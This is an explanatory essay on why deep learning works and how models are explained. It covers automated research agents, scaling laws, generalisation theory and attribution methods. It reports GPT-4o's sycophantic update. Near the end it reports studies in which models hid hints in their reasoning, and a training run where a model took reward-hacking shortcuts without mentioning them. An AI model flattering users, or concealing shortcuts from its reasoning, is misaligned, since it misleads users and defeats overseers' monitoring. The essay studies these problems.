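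Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that automates the search for better programs. Language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and a database selects which ones the models will try to improve next. One of the resulting programs assigns work to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a common calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time.

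In these cases the score measured almost exactly what Google wanted, such as getting the same answer in less time. The search also produced code that engineers can read, which Google DeepMind lists as an advantage for finding faults and predicting behaviour. The results show that a search can find an improvement without an explanation of why it works, but the code it produces is easier to explain than a trained network.

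More recent systems apply the loop to network design. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents wrote the code, ran the training experiments and chose every trial after the launch. They combined and adapted known techniques but proposed no architecture as new as the Transformer was when it was introduced.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of organising such agents. The agents started with a small language model and tried to reduce one measure at a time, such as its size or training time, while keeping its loss on held-out text below a fixed limit. Each search could run up to 100 ten-minute experiments. One of the simplest methods was the ordinary loop of keeping one design, trying one change, and adopting it if it helps. With Claude Opus 5 proposing the changes, this method cut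 the model from 50.3 million weights to 15.2 million and the training time from 600 seconds to 210. It came second overall, ahead of several more elaborate methods.

The quality of the proposals mattered a great deal. A conventional search with the same budget, which could only adjust a fixed list of settings, got no further than 26.4 million weights and 510 seconds. Chen and colleagues then used the agents' discoveries in a new search for a better model, and trained the result for an hour. Its loss on held-out text was about 2% lower than the original design's at nearly the same size. These are small models, and most of the comparisons used a single random seed, but the discoveries also helped in training that ran longer than the ten-minute test.

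The agents may have done well because they worked out why changes succeed. Smith (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Little Scientist*. His agent designed algorithms for finding patterns in DNA, and for each attempt it had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The agent's best algorithm outperformed a standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the procedure to test their effect, following a plan he had registered in advance.

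Seven of the ten versions Smith tried did no better than drawing separate programs from the same language model and keeping the best. The full procedure did worse than this baseline and generated seven to eight times as much text. The best version was a minimal loop that gave the model only the problem, the required format and its previous attempt. He concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already knows. One researcher's results on one kind of problem can't support so general a conclusion, but they do suggest that making an agent write down its reasons doesn't guarantee that those reasons contribute to its results.

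Experience with earlier experiments can help, however. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used language models to predict which changes to a training method would do best, drawing on records of more than 2,600 experiments. For one model, Qwen3, records from three other projects reduced the losses from choosing the wrong change by 78% compared with having no records. Developers can use such a predictor to answer some of Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions about design, and the answers carry over from one model to another, which is more than blind trial and error provides. But the predictor is also a neural network, so developers may get a correct forecast without learning the reason for it.

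### One run and no adequate score

*No Second Run* gives two conditions for the loop to work. Developers must be able to repeat trials many times, and the score must match the real goal. The first training stage of a large language model meets neither condition. One run takes months and hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time, so most projects can do only one at full length. The aim is a model that will improve a great deal in later training, and no single score measures this. A team can even raise the model's current scores in ways that leave it less room to improve later.

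Small trial runs are of limited use because an effect that is slight in a small model can become large in a big one. Testing a single suspected cause takes weeks of processor time, and most guesses never get a full test. *No Second Run* reports that its developers therefore had agents look for the causes of anomalies during training. Part of the model consists of specialised sub-networks that should share the work, and in an early trial run the agents noticed an unusual division of work among them. They traced this to a change in the training software that interacted with other settings.

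The agents completed five such diagnoses in about a month. After the same amount of training text, the main run averaged 56.8 on 22 tests, compared with 47.8 for the first trial run. The team had also changed the data and the training method, so it can't say how much of this gain came from the diagnoses. The project is evidence that developers look for causes when they can no longer try every option.

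The score can mislead even when trials are easy to run. A search that runs for days has many chances to exploit flaws in its test or let test questions into the training data. *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents improve a language model through long series of experiments, guards against this with a final test the agents never see. A hidden test protects against tuning a model to particular questions, but it can't help if nobody thought to include the right kind of question.

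### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company developed the update. Developers often test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the combined model. In part of the training, the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data.

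Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. As with batch normalisation and the larger step size, testing the changes separately hadn't shown their combined effect.

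This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and doesn't describe an ablation that would test it. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward but with the other changes would have shown how much that reward contributed. OpenAI didn't need to know the cause to withdraw the update.

The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests, including most of the behaviour tests. It had also done well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, including how often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with those of other users. A model trained to earn approval was likely to get good ratings whether or not its answers had improved, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault.

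Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Testing the model on conversations in which a user is plainly wrong and wants agreement might have been enough to prevent this mistake, without a causal explanation of the model.

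OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and by allowing testers' concerns to block a release even when the measurements look good. These steps should help if the same fault returns. The company said it would still rely partly on what it learns once people are using the model to catch faults that nobody has thought to measure.

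## Is there a theory that explains why training works?

Training adjusts a network to fit old examples, but developers want correct outputs for new ones. Statisticians have long been able to explain why fitting old examples should help with new ones, at least for small models. If a model fits many examples with only a few adjustable numbers, it has probably captured a real pattern, because it has too few numbers to memorise the examples. This explanation doesn't cover large networks, which often have far more weights than training examples.

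### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck. They trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. One network, with 1,649,402 weights (about 33 per photograph), got 100% of the random training labels right, which is possible only by memorising them. It got 9.78% of the test labels right, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the same network again got 100% on the training photographs, but it got 85.75% on the test photographs.

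Classical theory puts an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance by measuring how flexible a family of models is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the family can fit random labels. Deep networks can fit random labels perfectly, so the measure is at its maximum and the resulting bound allows a gap of any size.

The usual precautions against memorising don't explain the result either. Developers often penalise large weights and train on randomly cropped copies of the photographs. Using both raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The network that generalised and the network that memorised had the same design, size and training settings, and only the labels differed. A theory of why training works therefore has to refer to the data as well as to networks and gradient descent.

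### A preference for simple patterns

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this puzzle is neither new nor special to neural networks. His example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰ with adjustable coefficients. It has enough terms to pass through 151 points of pure noise. Suppose the loss also penalises large coefficients, more heavily for higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, the model will fit a straight line even though it could memorise noise, because the higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

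Wilson points to mathematics from before the deep learning era that covers such cases. In one version, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained model. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file of the model gives an upper limit. The formula doesn't include the number of weights.

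With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error rate at most 8 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't compress below about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the photographs could recover all the labels from it. The formula then gives a maximum gap of 107 points, which guarantees nothing. So the formula distinguishes the two networks, which the older measures did not. Useful networks need far more than 1,000 bits, but they can still have informative guarantees. Wilson cites a 2022 result that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on the same kind of photographs.

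This explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training produces compressible networks. Wilson suggests that among the weight settings that fit the data, those giving simple solutions take up most of the space, and a larger share of it in larger networks. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the training data, and these networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. If this holds generally, gradient descent is a practical way to find good weights but not the reason they are good. Wilson calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger networks an open question. He also grants that nobody fully understands why networks are so efficient at learning their own representations of data.

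The formula also applies only to new data from the same source. In the earlier example of cows that always stand on grass, the rule "look for grass" is as short as the rule "look for a cow", so the formula gives both the same guarantee.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept that networks tend to learn simple functions, but argue that explaining how this tendency arises requires a close study of training. They believe a theory of training is emerging and call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how weights change much as physics describes how bodies move. They don't claim to have this theory yet, and write that developers still discover most training methods by trial and error and theory has little influence on everyday practice.

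Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is hard to develop because training is complex. Researchers can inspect every part of it, but billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is possible:

- Researchers have solved some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to describe as they approach infinite size, as a gas does when it has a great many molecules.
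- Some overall measurements, including the loss, follow simple laws.
- Theorists have worked out the separate effects of some training settings.
- Different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can turn the same random input into nearly identical pictures.

The deep linear network is one of the simplified networks that researchers have solved. It leaves out the fixed function that each unit normally applies to its sum, so its layers only multiply and add. The smallest one has two weights in a row, y = w₂w₁x. It can compute the same functions as the single-weight model y = wx, but it learns differently.

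Let u be the product w₁w₂, and let s be the value of u that fits the data. With inputs scaled to an average square of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½(s − u)². The gradient with respect to w₁ is −w₂(s − u), so each weight moves at a speed that depends on the other. If the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, u changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t is training time. The exact solution, for a starting value u₀, is

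u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

This is an S-shaped curve. At first u barely changes, then it rises quickly and levels off at s.

A larger network can learn several patterns at once. Simon and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues for deep linear networks. Under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, training can be described by separate equations like this one, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. In each equation, s is the strength of that equation's pattern.

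Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong pattern at t = 1.04 and half of the weak one at t = 3.45. When it has learned 99% of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 2% of the weak one. A network with a single layer would reach the halfway point for both at about t = 0.69, so the second layer makes the network learn strong patterns first. The solution can also be used to calculate how the timing would change with a different strength or starting value, which makes this a causal explanation by Woodward's standard.

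Learning the strong patterns first could help a network generalise if those patterns are real and the weak ones are mostly noise. Ordinary networks, too, often learn simpler functions first. But a deep linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a general solution for networks that can do more.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

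Researchers can't solve the equations for a large language model, but they can often predict its loss from the losses of smaller ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss at the end of training. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the beginning of a text doesn't determine the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

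The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and a lower loss for a model a quarter of its size trained on more text with about the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Companies had been building networks that were too large for the amount of text they used to train them.

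The direction of the prediction was right, but the constants were wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published chart. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b too coarsely, from 0.2849 to 0.28, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

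*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the formula using only the smaller training runs. The table shows what each set of constants predicts for a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Source of the constants | E | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
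| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 2.02 |

The predicted losses are within 0.09 of each other, but the estimates of how much loss comes from limited data differ more than fourfold. A good fit to the total loss doesn't determine how much comes from each source, just as the epidemic model can fit early case numbers in two ways.

The formula was still in common use in 2026, when *Ambiguous Fits*, a study of the difficulties in estimating such laws, described the 2022 fitting method as widely used. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly for models that need much more computation than those used to fit it, and that the errors grow as that difference increases. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation,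 but developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it takes less computation to run afterwards.

### Why a scaling law is not a mechanism

Researchers can use a scaling law to answer some "what if things had been different" questions, such as what the loss would be with twice as much text. They have shown that model size and the amount of data affect the loss by deliberately varying both and measuring the result. But the law doesn't explain how more text lowers the loss. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's, which described how planets move before anyone could explain why.

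A scaling law can also predict the same loss for models that work differently. The 100 BERT models that differed so much on sentences with subject and object swapped all had the same size and training data, so a law based on those two factors would give the same prediction for all of them.

Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons for the form of their equation, but they fitted its numbers to data. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about ½, but the fitted exponents were much lower. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

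Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made progress on this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the fact that tokens are less correlated the further apart they are. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use real correlations only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals 1/√D, which is n = D^(1/(2β)).

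Using more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), then substituting the formula for n shows that the avoidable loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). For a collection of AI-written short stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. The exponent for Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The losses of small language models trained on each collection fell at rates consistent with these predictions.

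This is a mechanism for part of the scaling law. More training text helps because it reveals connections between words that are further apart. With the stories, ten times as much text makes the usable distance about 3.7 times as long. The evidence only covers distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in over 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ using trained language models, because there are too many possible passages to count directly. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

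### Finding the step size on a small model

Developers have to choose a step size for gradient descent, and the best size for a narrow network is usually too large for a wide one, because each unit adds up inputs from the whole previous layer. If a layer has 1,000 inputs equal to 1 and training raises every weight by 0.001, the sum rises by 1. With 10,000 such inputs, the same change to each weight raises the sum by 10.

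Yang and Hu (2021) studied networks as their width approaches infinity and worked out how to adjust the starting weights and step sizes so that training keeps changing the activations by a useful amount. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for hidden layers, which is to divide the step size by the width. With the full set of rules, called μP (maximal update parametrisation), a step size that works well on a small model should also work well on a large one.

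*σTransfer* (2026) describes the original demonstration, in which Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as training the large model once. However, *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't guarantee that the best batch size or training length will carry over.

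Later research casts doubt on the explanation for why μP works. In the example, the sum grows in proportion to the width only because all the changes push it in the same direction. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested assumptions of this kind and found that they hold only briefly at the start of realistic training. After that, changes stay similar across widths mainly because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that μP has its main effect early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay.

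μP's full set of rules may not be necessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that settings carry over about as well under standard training as under μP after one change, to the step size of the layer that turns tokens into numbers. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best step size carries over under μP, but only for deep linear networks.

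As with batch normalisation, developers have a method that works and an incomplete explanation of it, but here the theory came first and led researchers to the method. This is evidence that deep learning offers more than trial and error, although developers still have to search for the step size on the small model.

### Objections to the project

Theorists have been looking for a theory of deep learning for decades, so it is reasonable to doubt they will find one now. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks give researchers much more to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that theories of individual parts can be useful sooner, as μP already is.

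*Quick paper review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds this unconvincing. The reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that researchers have so far mostly used the theory to explain known results. The reviewer accepts μP as an exception but says that experiments or a toy model could have led to the same rules. That may be true, but it is easier to see which toy model would have been enough once the rules are known.

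Other critics think the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues say it needs both. That fits the random-label experiment, where changing only the data determined whether the network generalised. A sympathetic researcher in the field writes in *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* that they have yet to see a satisfying theory of data. They also think predicting scaling exponents would be a strong test of any theory, because each exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the design and the training method.

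Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved, and that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI. The reviewer considers this their weakest reply, partly because of doubts about how useful the current work is. The objection is about who will find the theory, so it doesn't count against there being one.

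A successful theory would mainly explain why fitting old examples produces correct outputs for new ones, which is the third "why" question. It could also partly explain why training gives a model certain tendencies, which is the second. For instance, it might show that training the skin-lesion model favours the unrelated mark because the mark is a stronger and simpler pattern than anything in the lesion.

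Such a theory would not answer the first question, why the model called one particular lesion cancerous. The LessWrong review makes the broader criticism that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare their project to physics and compare the study of what individual networks have learned to biology, and they expect each to need the other.

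## Can an answer be explained from its inputs, or by the model itself?

Someone who asks why a model classified a lesion as cancerous usually wants to know what in the photograph led to the label. A theory of training can't explain that, but attribution methods are meant to, by giving each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Language models seem to offer an easier way, because a user can ask one for its reasons.

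### Sharing out the credit

One common method uses a backward pass, like the one that computes the gradient for each weight in training, to calculate how making each pixel slightly brighter would change the output. Colouring each pixel by the size of this effect produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Its bright areas are where a small change would affect the output most.

Other methods make larger changes to the input. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, randomly alters an input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

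To use Shapley's formula, a researcher first picks a baseline value for each input to stand for its absence, such as grey for a pixel. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and all the others have their baseline values. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is how much the output changes when input i is added to S. The factorials weight these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real ones. The credits always add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output.

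Suppose a model has two inputs, each a switch that is on (1) or off (0). One version of the model outputs 1 only if both switches are on, and another outputs 1 if either is on. Both switches are on, and the baseline is off. Two switches can change in only two orders, so the credit for the first switch is

½ × [v(first only) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(second only)].

For the model that needs both switches, the first switch's credit is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. For the model that needs either, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The second switch gets the same credit in each model.

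Turning off one switch changes the first model's output, but changing the second model's output requires turning off both. All the credits are equal, so they don't show this difference, which an explanation should show by Woodward's standard.

LIME can miss the difference too. If it counts all four switch positions equally, the best-fitting sum gives each switch a weight of ½ in both models. LIME normally counts positions close to the real input more heavily, which makes the two results differ.

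Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that people should put more trust in an explanation when several methods agree on it. They add that the methods could all be wrong together, so each must first give consistent results in closely related cases. Even that may not be enough, because in the switch example SHAP and equally weighted LIME agree and would give the same ½ every time.

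The gradient does differ between the two models. Computing it requires letting the switches take values between off (0) and on (1), which a small network can handle. The network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both switches are fully on. Subtracting its output from x₁ + x₂ gives a second network, which outputs 1 when either switch is on. When both are on, the gradient for each switch is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

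| | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley credit for each switch | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient for each switch | 1 | 0 |
| Output after turning one switch off | 0 | 1 |
| Output after turning both switches off | 0 | 0 |

But a heat map of the second network would be blank, as if the switches had nothing to do with the output. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and no small change to either switch affects this output.

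### Exact explanations for small networks

Researchers can compute exact explanations for some networks. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the fact that many units only add up weighted inputs and replace negative results with zero. The possible inputs to such a network fall into regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the same units output zero, so the network computes each output as a single weighted sum of its inputs.

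The method answers a "why" question by listing the conditions that keep an input in its region and its output the same, then deleting the redundant ones. To answer a "why not" question, it searches outwards through neighbouring regions until it reaches one that gives the other output.

Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as "yes". In the network that needs both switches, the answer is "yes" because x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. In the other network, the search finds that the answer becomes "no" only when x₁ + x₂ is 0.5 or less. Turning one switch off lowers the sum to 1, which changes the first network's answer but not the second's. These conditions capture a difference between the networks that the Shapley credits miss.

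A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions. Far fewer usually occur in practice, but Woods and colleagues say that mapping all of them is generally infeasible even for small networks. Their search instead visits only the regions that matter for one question.

Another problem is the length of an exact explanation. For a photograph's label, it would be a list of inequalities, each of which might involve thousands of pixels. Schuster and Boge, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard, describe a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, and every simplification that helps a reader also leaves something out. They think a developer looking for a fault needs more detail than a user deciding whether to accept one prediction.

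### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

Checking an attribution is hard when nobody knows the rule the network follows. Yilun Zhou, a researcher quoted in MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, calls this circular, because a user would already have to understand the model to check the explanation against it.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a partial way round this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a heat map shows what a trained network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer closest to the output, and redrew the heat maps after each replacement.

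The plain gradient map and the map from Grad-CAM, a popular method, both changed, as they should. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, barely changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. They still showed a crisp outline of the object, although the network could no longer recognise anything. In another test, some methods produced similar maps for a normally trained network and one that had memorised random labels.

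An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, produced results much like some of the heat maps when run on the same pictures. A doctor who sees a tumour outlined in a heat map may take this as proof that the network used the tumour, when the method would have outlined it whether or not the network relied on it.

Failing the check rules a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the method is right. A map can depend on the weights and still mislead, as the blank map for the second switch network does. Some heat map methods passed, so the result doesn't count against all of them.

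Transformers contain attention weights, numbers that set how much the model draws on each part of its input, and researchers hoped to read explanations directly from them. Critics soon questioned whether attention was enough to explain what happens inside the model, according to Barez and colleagues, who compare this debate to the earlier one about saliency maps.

### A limit on what credits can show

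*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods whose credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and whose credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of the models' separate credits. Shapley values have both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input.

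Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on such credits is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a small change to the real input, for instance whether raising one feature would raise the output. This holds when the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks, because models with identical credits can behave in opposite ways around the input. In the switch example, someone who knows only that each switch has a credit of ½ would have to guess what turning one off does.

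This is a worst-case result, so credits may be much more reliable for the networks people actually train than for the ones in the proof. But the credits come with no guarantee, so a user needs some further reason to trust them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it; for the switches, this takes one more run.

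### What attribution is good for

Attribution is easier to defend when the question is narrower. Shapley values were designed to divide a total fairly among contributors whose effects overlap, and they do that. If two switches produce an output only when both are on, or if either one is enough, there is no reason to give one more credit than the other. But these shares don't predict what would happen if one switch were removed.

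Choosing a different baseline can also make the question more precise. Suppose the baseline has the first switch on and the second off. In the model that needs both switches, the second now gets all the credit, while in the model that needs only one, neither gets any. These credits correctly show what would happen if the second switch were turned off. But the person choosing the baseline has to know which comparison matters, and a photograph allows countless comparisons.

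Attribution can also suggest what to test. Schuster and Boge write that SHAP doesn't generally establish causes, but can sometimes identify candidate causes for researchers to confirm by experiment. DeGrave and colleagues did this when maps of their chest X-rays led them to swap the side markers. They based their conclusion on the swap, so it didn't depend on the maps being right. Zhou suggests a similar use, checking whether a map highlights a watermark or the tumour.

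A counterfactual explanation is more direct for users who want to know how to change a result, because it gives a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In MIT CSAIL's example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. For the switches, the explanation would be "turn off either one" in the first model and "turn off both" in the second. Often many different changes would reverse a decision, though, so an explanation that lists only one may leave out the factor the applicant most needs to know about.

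All of these uses are better suited to a developer who will test the explanation than to a doctor who has to act on it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led a research group on machine learning and health at MIT, told MIT CSAIL that explanations make experts and nonexperts overconfident in a system's advice. She warned against using them to decide when to trust a model.

### Asking the model for its reasons

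Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be a cause of the answer, because the model processes what it has already written each time it produces a new token. But producing each token also involves a great deal of computation in the model's activations, none of which has to appear in the text. The written reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, but it can sound plausible without doing so.

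In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention what had influenced their answers. They changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. In one version, the correct option in the worked examples before the question was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. On a set of 13 reasoning tasks, these changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and of 426 such explanations the researchers read, only one mentioned the change that had swayed the model.

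Those models had no special training in reasoning. Developers have since produced reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought because training rewards them for correct answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

The researchers gave each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers corrected for changes that would have happened by chance, then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's data, and a message offering an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation.

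When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek R1 was 39%. When the hint was the unauthorised answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

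The researchers then trained a model further by rewarding correct answers. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

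Because only the hint changed between the two versions of a question, this is good evidence that the models' stated reasoning left out a cause. It isn't evidence that the rest of the reasoning was false or that the omission was deliberate. The study also can't show how the models reached their answers. Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is no more reliable. When asked how it had added two numbers, one model described a different method from the one researchers found in its internals.

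### Penalising what a model writes

Developers might try to make reasoning more trustworthy by penalising models for writing about bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident. A penalty meant for shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

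Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On the same scale, the number it took silently rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the telltale words would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

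Google also examined a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the penalised run. That was one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact rates may not carry over. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

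The damage isn't inevitable. OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of several of its models during training, but found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed. The effect probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts.

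Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good could also change the reasoning. If developers read the reasoning to find shortcuts and then adjust the training to remove them, over many runs they may also unintentionally select models whose reasoning doesn't reveal shortcuts.

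### When a task is too hard to do without writing

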